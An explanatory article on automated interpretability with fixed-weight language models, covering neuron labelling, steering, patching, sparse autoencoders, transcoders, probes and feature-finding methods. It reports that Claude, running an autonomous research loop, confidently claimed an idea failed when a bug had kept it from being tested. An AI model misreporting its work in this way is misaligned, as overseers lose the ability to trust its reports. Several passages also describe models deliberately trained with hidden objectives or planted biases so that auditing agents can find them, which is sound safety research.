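# Automated interpretability agents built on fixed-weight language models

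## What these systems consist of and where weights can change

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems, mostly large language models, to find out what happens inside neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer, so reading the code doesn't reveal how the network works. Interpretability researchers try to find this out, and for years they did so largely by hand. Language models now do part of this work, often without being retrained for it and with their weights unchanged throughout the job.

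In an early and much-cited study, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023), OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and far smaller language model. For each neuron, GPT-4 received snippets of text with figures for how strongly the neuron fired on them, and wrote a short explanation of what made it fire. According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-4 then used the explanation to simulate how the neuron would fire, and the explanation's score came from comparing this simulation with the real firing.

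The instructions for a labelling model fit in a paragraph. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, includes its version. The labelling model receives a list of documents, ordered from strongest activation to weakest, with the activating words between double angle brackets. It must say in one sentence what the neuron responds to, without being too specific, and pay attention to capitals and punctuation.

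According to OpenAI's announcement, the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, received an explanation that scored 0.8 or more.

OpenAI's system had the same basic parts as later ones. GPT-2 was the target model, the one under study. GPT-4 was both the interpreter model, which writes the explanations, and the judge model, which scores them. The code that ran GPT-2 and recorded its neurons' activations was a tool. A black-box tool uses only the target's inputs and outputs, while a white-box tool reads or changes its internals. An interpreter model is an agent when it chooses its own next step, calls tools and continues based on the results. OpenAI's interpreter was not an agent, because it did not choose which snippets it received.

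Interpretability research moved from manual inspection to agents in about a decade. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected neurons one by one and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. By 2022, human labellers followed written criteria. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) quotes one that counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. One-pass labelling by machine began in 2022 with neurons in image models and extended to language models in 2023. Agents that choose their own experiments, including MAIA (the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), followed in 2023 and 2024. Auditing agents, which search a whole model for hidden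 objectives and other flaws, began to appear in 2025.

### The internal parts under study

An activation is the set of numbers a network computes internally for a given input. A neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer. It has one value for each word, and it fires when that value is high. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts, so they are less natural to label than they would be if each stood for one idea.

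Researchers therefore often label features instead. A feature here is a direction in activation space, a weighted mix of many neurons, meant to represent one concept. Barez and colleagues require that a feature match its concept well and that changing the feature also change the behaviour associated with that concept. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, includes a feature from the smallest GPT-2 that GPT-3.5 labelled "keywords related to Marvel Cinematic Universe (MCU) characters and franchise aspects". GPT-4o-mini gave the same feature the broader label "references to the Marvel Cinematic Universe (MCU)".

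A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. One small circuit, made of two attention heads, lets a model continue the sequence A B C A B with C. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. The first head writes information about each token (a word or piece of a word) into the position after it. The second uses that information to find the token that followed the earlier B.

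Labels written from snippets describe what makes a neuron fire but not what its firing does, a limitation OpenAI acknowledged. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might help capitalize the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences. Distinguishing between these cases requires intervening on the neuron.

In steering, researchers add a direction to a model's activations while it runs and observe the output. To make a model less inclined to flatter, they can run it on pairs of texts, one that maintains an honest assessment under pressure and one that abandons it. They average the difference in activations over the pairs and add that average to the model's activations at every step of a new answer.

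Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and M measures how far the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome". The experimenter runs the prompt, then runs it again with one layer's activation copied from a run about Italy. The importance of that layer is

$$s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run}).$$

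A large value means the layer carried something the answer depended on. A value near zero suggests the layer did not matter but does not prove it, because networks often have backup pathways that take over.

### Running a model, computing gradients, updating weights

Running a model means passing an input through its layers to produce an output. Recording activations, steering and patching all count as running the model, since each reads or replaces some intermediate values during an otherwise ordinary run.

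Computing a gradient requires a backward pass after the forward pass. The gradient is a list of numbers giving the rate at which some output quantity would change if an input, an activation or a weight changed slightly. Computing it leaves the model unchanged.

A weight update uses such a gradient to alter the network. In the simplest form each weight w becomes

$$w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

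where L is the error to be reduced and η is a small step size. Training repeats this step very many times. People run the two together because every ordinary training step contains a gradient computation, but a gradient computation on its own trains nothing.

Reading a middle layer as a list of words shows the difference well, because researchers have done it in all three ways. The logit lens takes the activation $h_\ell$ at layer ℓ and multiplies it by $W_U$, the matrix with which the model turns its last layer into scores for words. That needs only a run. It also assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is often false. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this with gradients. Its makers backpropagated from the final layer to layer ℓ on 1,000 prompts and averaged the results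 into one matrix,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right],$$

which translates a middle activation into final-layer terms before $W_U$ is applied. No weight changes. The tuned lens, by contrast, learns its translation: gradient descent fits a matrix and an offset for every layer until the lens's predictions come close to the model's own. The target keeps its weights here too, but somebody has trained a new small network.

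The Jacobian lens, which is not trained, shows a model's intermediate steps better than the tuned lens, which is. It brings out concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output, while the tuned lens tends to jump ahead to the model's final answer, more so than the plain logit lens. However, the Jacobian lens names only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

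Methods for finding circuits can also work with or without gradients. ACDC patches one connection at a time and needs a separate run for each connection it tests. Edge attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. However, gradients give only a first-order approximation, and it is unclear how good that approximation is (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn a mask that switches connections off. Methods that learn a mask usually find smaller circuits, but the result can depend on settings such as the learning rate.

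### How a model with fixed weights improves during a task

A language model's output depends on its weights and its context, which is the text it receives as input, so better context can improve the output without changing the weights. For example, OpenAI raised the scores of GPT-4's neuron explanations by having the model propose counterexamples to them, then revise the explanations based on how the neuron responded.

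Agents go further by gathering the context themselves. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes agents from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that could query an artificial neuron with words of their choosing. An agent might try "tree", "happiness" and "car", get the highest value for "car", and then test planes and boats to see whether the neuron responds to transport in general. The agents still failed to describe almost half of the test functions accurately. Starting them with a few relevant inputs improved their accuracy significantly, again without training.

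Software around the model can also improve results. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent uncovered a target's hidden goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fix on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings in an outer loop, the rate rose to 42% without any weight update. The researchers had developed the agent on the same test, so both figures may overstate its performance.

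Such improvement lasts only as long as the context. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from January 2026, calls in-context learning temporary and contrasts it with edits to a model's weights, which persist. Notes in a file can carry findings into the next session, but the agent has to reread and use them, and Anthropic's agents had trouble keeping track of a long investigation.

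Replacing the model with a more capable one can also improve a system's results, without any learning during the work. OpenAI's explanations, for example, got better when a more capable model wrote them. That model had been trained beforehand, and "fixed-weight" means only that its weights didn't change while it was doing this work.

### Where a weight update can occur

Any of the networks in such a system could be trained, most obviously the target. Barez's agenda proposes that an expert, such as a doctor, should be able to point out a faulty assumption in a model, and an agent would then find the components responsible and change them permanently. The interpreter could also be trained. The system in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) learned to label neurons in image models from a collection of human descriptions, whereas GPT-4 labelled neurons from a prompt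 alone.

Measuring tools often need training even when both language models stay frozen. Examples include the tuned lens and sparse autoencoders, the small networks that supply most of the features now in use. Some tools are themselves language models. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt and has an unmodified model describe it, while LatentQA fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations. Some judges are also trained. The MIT team trained a model specifically to grade descriptions, whereas OpenAI used GPT-4 unmodified.

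Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test whether an auditor finds it. Anthropic's 13% and 42% both come from a target of this kind. Auditing an ordinary model requires no such training, but without it there would be little ground truth for measuring the auditor. The training recipe also affects the measurement. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that reason about clinical cases and set an auditing agent to find them. The more often an organism stated its bias, the better the agent did with black-box tools (a rank correlation of 0.79). A high score may therefore reflect the organism's tendency to state its bias as much as the auditor's skill.

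The consequences of changing weights depend on which network changes. Updating the target changes what is being studied, so earlier explanations of it need to be rechecked. Training the interpreter on a judge's scores can teach it to write what the judge rewards, and if the judge also changes, scores from before and after that change are no longer comparable. A new sparse autoencoder leaves the target unchanged but changes the features used to describe it afterwards.

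### Three readings of a rule against AI training AI

If a developer or regulator banned AI systems from training AI systems, the rule could forbid updates to any neural network, to any language model, or only to a successor model, meaning one intended to replace or surpass the models now in use. These three versions are a way to sort the methods and don't come from any statute, company policy or paper named above. The table assumes that the target is a language model and that an agent does the training.

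| Network that the agent updates | Rule covers any network | Rule covers any language model | Rule covers successors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if the changed model is to be the next version |
| Interpreter model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, unless it is itself a successor |
| Small measuring tool (sparse autoencoder, probe, tuned lens) | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
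| Measuring tool that is a language model (LatentQA) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Judge model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Model organism | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

Even under the strictest reading of the rule, an agent could still prompt the target, record and patch its activations, steer it, and compute gradients for a Jacobian lens or a circuit. It could also use a sparse autoencoder that human researchers had already trained and put on a site such as Neuronpedia, because the rule covers only what AI systems train. If the rule also barred tools trained by humans, the agent would lose most of its features as well.

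Some methods don't fit neatly under any of the readings. Edge Pruning learns a mask by gradient descent, but the mask is hardly a network. PISCES, a method for erasing a concept from a model, permanently changes a language model's weights without training the model. It passes vectors from those weights through a sparse autoencoder, makes the coefficients of the unwanted features negative, and writes the result back. A rule would therefore have to refer to weight changes, not just training, to cover PISCES.

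## Training sparse autoencoders, transcoders and probes

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and probes are small models that researchers train on a target model's activations to interpret them. Training updates their weights but not the target's. Researchers need these tools because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning each responds to several unrelated concepts.

### Why neurons are poor units to label

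Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, found that GPT-2 Large uses one group of neurons for all seven days of the week, plus separate neurons for each day. Amplifying the shared group raised the model's raw scores for all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to Sunday raised the score for "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six. The best label for a shared neuron would therefore be something like "days of the week", which omits how the model distinguishes Sunday from Monday.

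A common explanation for such sharing is the superposition hypothesis, that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A model that uses these extra directions has to spread its features over shared neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own.

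A transformer's neurons are in its multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives each neuron at least some meaning as a unit. The residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, has no such operation. Rotating its coordinates, along with the weights that read and write them, would not change the model's computation, so a single coordinate is close to arbitrary.

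### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

To train an SAE, researchers run the target over a large body of text and record the activations at one place in the network. These vectors are the training data. For each activation h, with d numbers, the encoder computes m feature values, where m is much larger than d:

$$z = f(W_e h + b_e).$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

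$$\hat h = W_d z + b_d = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the i-th column of $W_d$. It is the direction that feature i stands for, and $z_i$ is the strength of that feature on this input. In the standard version f is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, and training minimizes

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, weighted by λ, that discourages using many features at once. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but the derivative of that number is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not optimize it.

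Training could lower the L1 penalty without switching any feature off, by making every $z_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long. Researchers usually prevent this by holding each $d_i$ at length one. The penalty also causes shrinkage, where feature values come out too low even when the feature is clearly present.

Two newer designs avoid shrinkage by changing f. Write $a = W_e h + b_e$ for the values before f acts on them. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest and discards the rest:

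$$z_i = a_i \ \text{if } a_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest, otherwise } 0 .$$

This fixes the number of active features directly, commonly at between 32 and 150. A variant, BatchTopK, sets the budget for a whole batch of activations, so that a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold $\tau_i$ for each feature:

$$z_i = a_i \ \text{if } a_i > \tau_i, \text{ otherwise } 0 .$$

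The jump at JumpReLU's threshold has no useful derivative, so training uses an approximate one. In the comparisons that Barez and colleagues review, JumpReLU gives the best reconstruction for a given number of active features but needs the most tuning. Better reconstruction doesn't reliably make the features more useful in later tasks.

In every version, training updates only the encoder, the decoder and any thresholds. The activation h enters the loss as fixed data, so gradients don't flow back to the network that produced it. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) also describes training the SAE while the base model stays frozen.

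### One training step by hand

Suppose the activation is h = (1, 0) and the SAE has three features with directions

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), \quad d_3 = (-0.6, 0.8).$$

Let the rows of the encoder, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, start out equal to these directions. Keep the biases at zero, use ReLU, and set λ = 0.1. The encoder gives 1, 0.6 and −0.6, and ReLU turns the last into zero, so z = (1, 0.6, 0). The decoder gives

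$$\hat h = 1\,(1, 0) + 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1.36,\ 0.48).$$

The error is $e = \hat h - h = (0.36, 0.48)$, with a squared length of 0.36. The penalty is 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16, so the loss is 0.52.

For an active feature, the loss changes with the feature's value at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = 2\, e \cdot d_i + \lambda ,$$

which is 0.82 for feature 1 and 1.30 for feature 2. Both are positive, so both values should fall. The chain rule turns these rates into gradients for the weights:

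$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = 2 z_i\, e .$$

With a step size of 0.1, the encoder rows become

$$w_1 = (1, 0) - 0.1 \times 0.82\,(1, 0) = (0.918,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (0.6, 0.8) - 0.1 \times 1.30\,(1, 0) = (0.47,\ 0.8).$$

The same rule moves $d_1$ to (0.928, −0.096) and $d_2$ to (0.557, 0.742). Rescaling them to length one gives (0.995, −0.103) and (0.6, 0.8). On the same activation, the SAE now produces z = (0.918, 0.47, 0) and reconstructs h as roughly (1.20, 0.28). The loss has fallen from 0.52 to about 0.26. The value of feature 2, which wasn't needed to reconstruct this activation, has fallen by 22%, while that of feature 1 has fallen by only 8%.

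Feature 3 hasn't changed because it is inactive, and ReLU's flat slope below zero gives inactive features a gradient of zero. If feature 3 stays below zero on every activation in the training data, no later step will change it. Barez and colleagues report that such dead features can make up 10–50% of a badly tuned SAE. One remedy is to restart them from activations that the SAE reconstructs poorly.

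Other faults are harder to spot because the features involved look normal. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific feature fires instead. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not fire on "short" if there is a separate feature for that word, so anyone using the general feature as a detector will miss cases. Features also depend on the random seed. Two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds often share fewer than half of their features, and the shared ones are mostly frequent and clear-cut. A feature's label therefore describes one way of dividing up the activations, and another equally good dictionary may divide them differently.

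### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one point but not how the network computed it. Someone tracing a circuit could put one SAE before an MLP block and another after it, but the path between the two sets of features would still run through the block's polysemantic neurons. The effect of an input feature on an output feature would depend on the rest of the input.

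A transcoder learns to replace the block. It reads the block's input and predicts its output through sparse features:

$$z = f(W_e h^{\text{in}} + b_e), \qquad \hat h^{\text{out}} = W_d z + b_d .$$

A transcoder's loss has the same form as an SAE's, with $h^{\text{out}}$ as the vector to match, and the target model again stays frozen. Each feature reads along one fixed direction and writes along another. Circuit tracing needs the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j for every link between them. Setting aside attention and normalization, this contribution is $z_i\,(d_i \cdot w_j)$, the activation of i times the dot product of i's write direction and j's read direction.

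A concept that persists through ten layers could still appear as ten separate transcoder features, each copying the last. Cross-layer transcoders avoid this. Their features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer ℓ′ is the sum of what every layer up to ℓ′ contributes:

$$\hat h^{\text{out}}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_d^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell .$$

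Researchers can replace all of a model's MLP blocks with transcoders and trace circuits in the resulting replacement model. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of prompts. To make the two match exactly on a particular prompt, researchers add correction terms and hold attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the resulting circuit can't show why the model attended where it did.

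The cost rises steeply with depth. If a model has L layers of width d and each layer gets ed features, the number of parameters is

$$\frac{e d^2}{2}\,(L^2 + 3L),$$

so going from 20 layers to 40 multiplies it by about 3.7. Barez and colleagues give a figure of about 3,844 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, for a full set on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes two ways to cope: code that exploits the sparsity, which makes the computation grow roughly in line with the number of layers, and splitting the decoder weights across many devices.

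### Linear probes

A probe starts from a concept that somebody has already chosen. Researchers collect texts that do and don't show it, record the target's activations, and fit a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}} .$$

Here p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. With a label y of 1 or 0, the loss is $-y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$, and its gradient with respect to w is $(p - y)\,h$. If the probe gives 0.7 to a text that shows the concept, a step of size η adds 0.3ηh to w, so the probe will score similar activations higher. Training changes only the probe's d + 1 parameters.

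Barez and colleagues report that probes and other supervised methods often beat SAEs at detecting concepts and steering when labelled data exist. Researchers have used probes to find the internal signs of refusals and planted backdoors. But a probe can't find a concept that nobody has labelled. It also shows only that the information is present in the activation, not that the model uses it.

### Gemma Scope and the reuse of published dictionaries

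Training a dictionary of features for a whole model takes far more compute than training a probe for one concept. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public release for its Gemma 2 models, contains hundreds of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with tens of millions of features in total. According to *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), producing it took 4 to 16 billion tokens of text for each SAE, roughly 20 pebibytes of stored activations, and over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

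In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models. It has SAEs at three sites in every layer, plus transcoders, for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the largest SAEs, with about a million features, cover four layers of each model, and cross-layer transcoders cover only the two smallest models. All of them use JumpReLU, with an extra penalty on features that fire too often and a training loss that reduces absorption. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes Google DeepMind's figures of about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters.

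Later users don't have to repeat this training. The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* shows how to load an SAE with a few lines of code. The user then runs Gemma up to the right layer and passes the activation through the published encoder, which takes one matrix multiplication and a threshold. To steer with a feature, the user adds its decoder direction to the activation. Neither running the encoder nor steering requires computing gradients. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), for example, AI agents search a published dictionary of 131,072 features for one layer of Gemma 2 at a time, and nobody trains an SAE for the test.

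A dictionary fits only the activations it was trained on. Its directions have no meaning in another model's activation space, which often has a different number of dimensions. They also don't carry over to another layer, or from the residual stream to the output of an attention block. The training text matters too. An SAE trained on general web pages, for example, is unlikely to have learned features for rare legal terms.

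It is less clear whether a fine-tuned model needs a new SAE. An SAE trained on the original model will still run on the fine-tuned one and may describe most of its activations well, but it has no feature for a direction that only appeared during fine-tuning, which may be what an auditor is looking for. Google DeepMind trained separate SAEs for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3. A user can check an old SAE without training anything by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much the model's predictions get worse.

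Researchers also need to train a new dictionary when they change what counts as one activation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs trained on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. These give one short list of features for the turn, while an ordinary SAE gives a list for every token. In one example, the chatbot answered a number puzzle wrongly. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, whereas the strongest turn-level feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A judge model chose the turn-level features as the better full description 77% of the time. The turn-level features were less useful for picking out the right turn from ten (74% correct, against 95% for ordinary features) because they lose specific words and phrases.

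### Reference feature atlases

Retraining a dictionary for every new model also means labelling every feature again. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes training one dictionary on several models together and attaching later models to it. This dictionary, the atlas, has 65,536 features and was trained on 150 million tokens. Its encoder takes the activations of four reference models on the same text and produces a single list of feature values, $z_A$, and each model has its own decoder. Because the features belong to the atlas, researchers need to label them only once.

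To attach a new model, an auditor keeps the atlas fixed and fits a matrix $D$ that predicts the new model's activations from the feature values, $h \approx D z_A$. This is ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and it can be solved with a formula instead of gradient descent. One such fit used 52,622 tokens, whereas retraining a full SAE in the same study used 400 million. However, the encoder needs the reference models' activations, so the auditor also has to run all four reference models on every text.

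The remainder that the atlas can't reconstruct, $h - D z_A$, may contain something specific to the new model. Wu and Che train a small SAE on this remainder, with 4,096 features and a few hundred transcripts, so the method still requires gradient training, but much less of it.

Wu and Che tested the method on Mistral and Qwen, attaching each model to an atlas built without it. They fine-tuned three hidden objectives into each model, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The small SAE ranked a feature for the planted objective first in all six runs (three random seeds per model). On Mistral, the best matching feature ranked 12th on average in an SAE trained from scratch, and 9th in a dictionary trained jointly on Mistral and a reference model. They didn't retrain these competitors for Qwen.

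The test was easier than a real audit because the ranking compared transcripts that displayed the planted objective with transcripts that did not, so the auditor already knew which prompts brought it out. The atlas can also miss a flaw that all the reference models share, because that flaw will look normal. In addition, not every model attaches well to the atlas. Replacing Mistral's activations with the atlas version disturbed its predictions about as much as it did for one of the reference models, but for Qwen the disturbance was about seven times as large as when Qwen was itself a reference model.

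### Finding directions without gradient training

Several older methods need no gradient descent. The simplest is to label raw neurons, which requires no preparation, but neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The logit lens, which turns an activation into scores for words, also works on single directions. Shafran and colleagues multiplied features from later layers by the model's output matrix and described each feature based on the words whose scores it raised or lowered most.

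The difference of means is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it, as in the earlier example of steering against flattery. Like a probe, it needs labelled texts, but computing it takes only averaging and subtraction. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a new kind of SAE, acknowledges recent findings that this simple method can beat SAEs at steering. However, the resulting direction also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets of texts.

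Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. But a concept can matter without causing much variation, and the directions for different concepts need not be at right angles. In the benchmarks that Barez and colleagues cite, PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, at both steering and detecting concepts.

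Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions along which activations have an unusual distribution, rather than a large variance. Activations along a direction that represents one concept should be near zero on most tokens and large on a few, while a random mixture of many concepts tends towards a bell curve. After centring the activations and rescaling them to equal variance in every direction, ICA repeatedly adjusts a rotation to make the distributions along the new axes as far from bell-shaped as possible. One component that Liu and Han found in GPT-2 Small scored −22.4 on the word "after" in a sentence about playing after homework, and −1.0 on "when" in the same position.

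Earlier researchers found independent component analysis (ICA) no better than SAEs on language models, which Liu and Han attribute to the software. Standard ICA rejects a whole layer if even one component fails to converge, and on a million activations it accepted only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Scaling every activation to the same length raised the number to 8, and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had converged raised it to 10. Liu and Han looked for fewer components in the layers that still failed.

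With these changes they applied ICA to GPT-2 Small and to two models of about 2 billion parameters. Annotators gave a usable label to 142 of 150 randomly chosen components and were highly confident about 127. A second expert tested those 127 with new prompts, fully supporting 121 of the labels and partly supporting the other 6. On SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, ICA was competitive with public SAEs when a classifier could use only a few features to recognize a topic. It beat them at removing information about one topic, while leaving other topics alone, by deleting a small or moderate number of features.

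These results hold for small models and short lists of features. With more features deleted, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better. ICA can find at most d components in a d-dimensional space, whereas an SAE can have many times that number, so ICA can't replace a large dictionary in a search for rare concepts. Liu and Han acknowledge that the deletion test is also sensitive to its settings. They recommend ICA as a first look at a model, to help decide where a full SAE is worth training. Many of the ICA components had no close match in the public SAEs, so the two methods partly find different features.

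Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, the method of Shafran and colleagues, works on MLP neurons. It arranges the activations for n tokens as the columns of a matrix A and looks for two smaller matrices with

$$A \approx Z Y, \qquad Y \ge 0 .$$

Each column of Z is a feature, a weighted group of neurons, and Y records how much each feature contributes to each token. These contributions can't be negative, so Y can only add features together, not subtract them. The algorithm alternates between solving for Z with a formula and rescaling the entries of Y, and keeps only the largest weights in each feature. A user can then read off which neurons make up a feature and which tokens gave rise to it.

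On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, these features detected concepts about as well as public SAEs. They steered the models better than the SAEs did and often matched or beat the difference of means. But the researchers extracted at most 500 features, while a public dictionary has tens of thousands, and compared them with random samples of 100 SAE features. In every steering test, the model continued the same opening words, "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini graded the results. Its grades agreed well with human ones on 50 examples. The researchers also left out ICA because of the earlier poor results that Liu and Han have since questioned, so nobody has yet compared the two methods directly.

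| Method | Labelled texts needed | Number of directions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | No | One per neuron | Many respond to several concepts |
| Logit lens | No | One per token in the vocabulary | Assumes middle layers use the last layer's coordinates |
| Difference of means | Yes | One per labelled concept | Picks up other differences between the two sets |
| PCA | No | At most d | Favours variation over meaning |
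| ICA | No | At most d | Too few directions for rare concepts |
| Semi-nonnegative factorization | No | Chosen by the user, under 500 in tests | Untested at the size of a public SAE |

An agent that is not allowed to train any network could therefore still look for features in a model that has no published dictionary. It would get hundreds or a few thousand directions per layer, and the evidence that these are as good as SAE features comes from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

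### Claude improves SAE training on synthetic data

An agent that is allowed to train small networks can also try to improve the training method. In March 2026 a researcher in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, had Claude Opus 4.6 try this with SAEs and described the results in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. Claude ran in a loop, each time choosing an idea, writing the code, training SAEs and reporting the outcome. It trained only SAEs, and its own weights stayed fixed.

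The training data were artificial activations built from about 16,000 known features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies, so the researcher could score an SAE directly against the true features. One score, F1, measures how accurately the SAE's features detect the true ones, with 1 meaning no misses and no false alarms. The best earlier SAE had scored 0.88. Claude reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, with occasional human input. The 0.97 matched the score of logistic regression probes. The average match between learned and true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match.

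The most original change came from a 2010 paper on sparse coding that the researcher hadn't known about. An ordinary SAE encodes an activation once. Claude's version decodes the result, checks what is missing, and uses that to correct the first attempt:

$$z' = \text{TopK}\big(a + 0.3\, W_e\,(h - \hat h)\big).$$

Claude also found, without prompting, a loss function that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples, though this helped only a little. The researcher contributed more to the other three improvements. One was to start with a large k and lower it during training, which Claude found as an option in the researcher's existing code. The researcher hinted at the second and proposed the third.

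Claude made mistakes that a careful researcher would try to catch. In one experiment, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It noticed the bug only after the researcher told it to check whether the code was running. It also kept building on its first successes and needed prompting to try something different.

The researcher could not confirm the gains on SAEs for real language models. On those SAEs, the correction step seemed to break at a strength of 0.3, the best setting on synthetic data, and at lower strengths its effect was too small to distinguish from noise. SAEBench scores vary from run to run and often conflict with each other, so properly testing a single change can cost more than $1,000 in compute. The researcher also suspects that Claude overfit its changes to the one synthetic data set it used to both develop and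 score them. A reader who had given Claude agents the same task reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, also untested on SAEBench.

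## Labelling neurons and features from examples

In one-pass labelling, researchers run a large body of text through the target model and store the activations of each unit (a neuron or SAE feature). They then show a frozen interpreter model a single batch of passages in which the unit fired, and the interpreter writes a label. A judge model scores the label by using it to predict where the unit fires in other passages.

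### From stored activations to a label

The text that researchers run through the target model determines which features they can label, because a feature that never fires on one sample of text may fire on another. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, collected activations from Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens, split into passages of 256 tokens. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, 30% of the features fired 200 times or fewer, and half of those never fired. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, 5% of features never fired. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%.

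The next choice is which passages to show the interpreter. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that for OpenAI's 2023 study, researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the 20 on which a neuron fired most, because this worked better than random examples. But the strongest passages can be unrepresentative. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If all the strongest passages contain "don't stop", the interpreter may leave out "won't", making the label too narrow. The label can also be too broad, if the interpreter ignores the context and writes only "the word 'stop'".

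Paulo and colleagues compared ways of sampling passages to label more than 500 features. Labels written from the passages that activated a feature most strongly were short and specific. They were good at ruling out passages where the feature was inactive but missed many weaker activations. Labels written from passages across the whole range of activation strengths covered more of the weak activations but were sometimes too vague to be informative. These broader labels scored higher on average, partly because the test passages also came from the whole range.

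Paulo and colleagues showed the interpreter 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activation strengths listed after each one. Excerpts this short can't produce a good label for a feature that depends on text from a page earlier. Showing more excerpts raised scores slightly. Asking the interpreter to reason step by step hardly helped, and in EleutherAI's earlier tests it made labels vaguer, because the model focused on irrelevant details.

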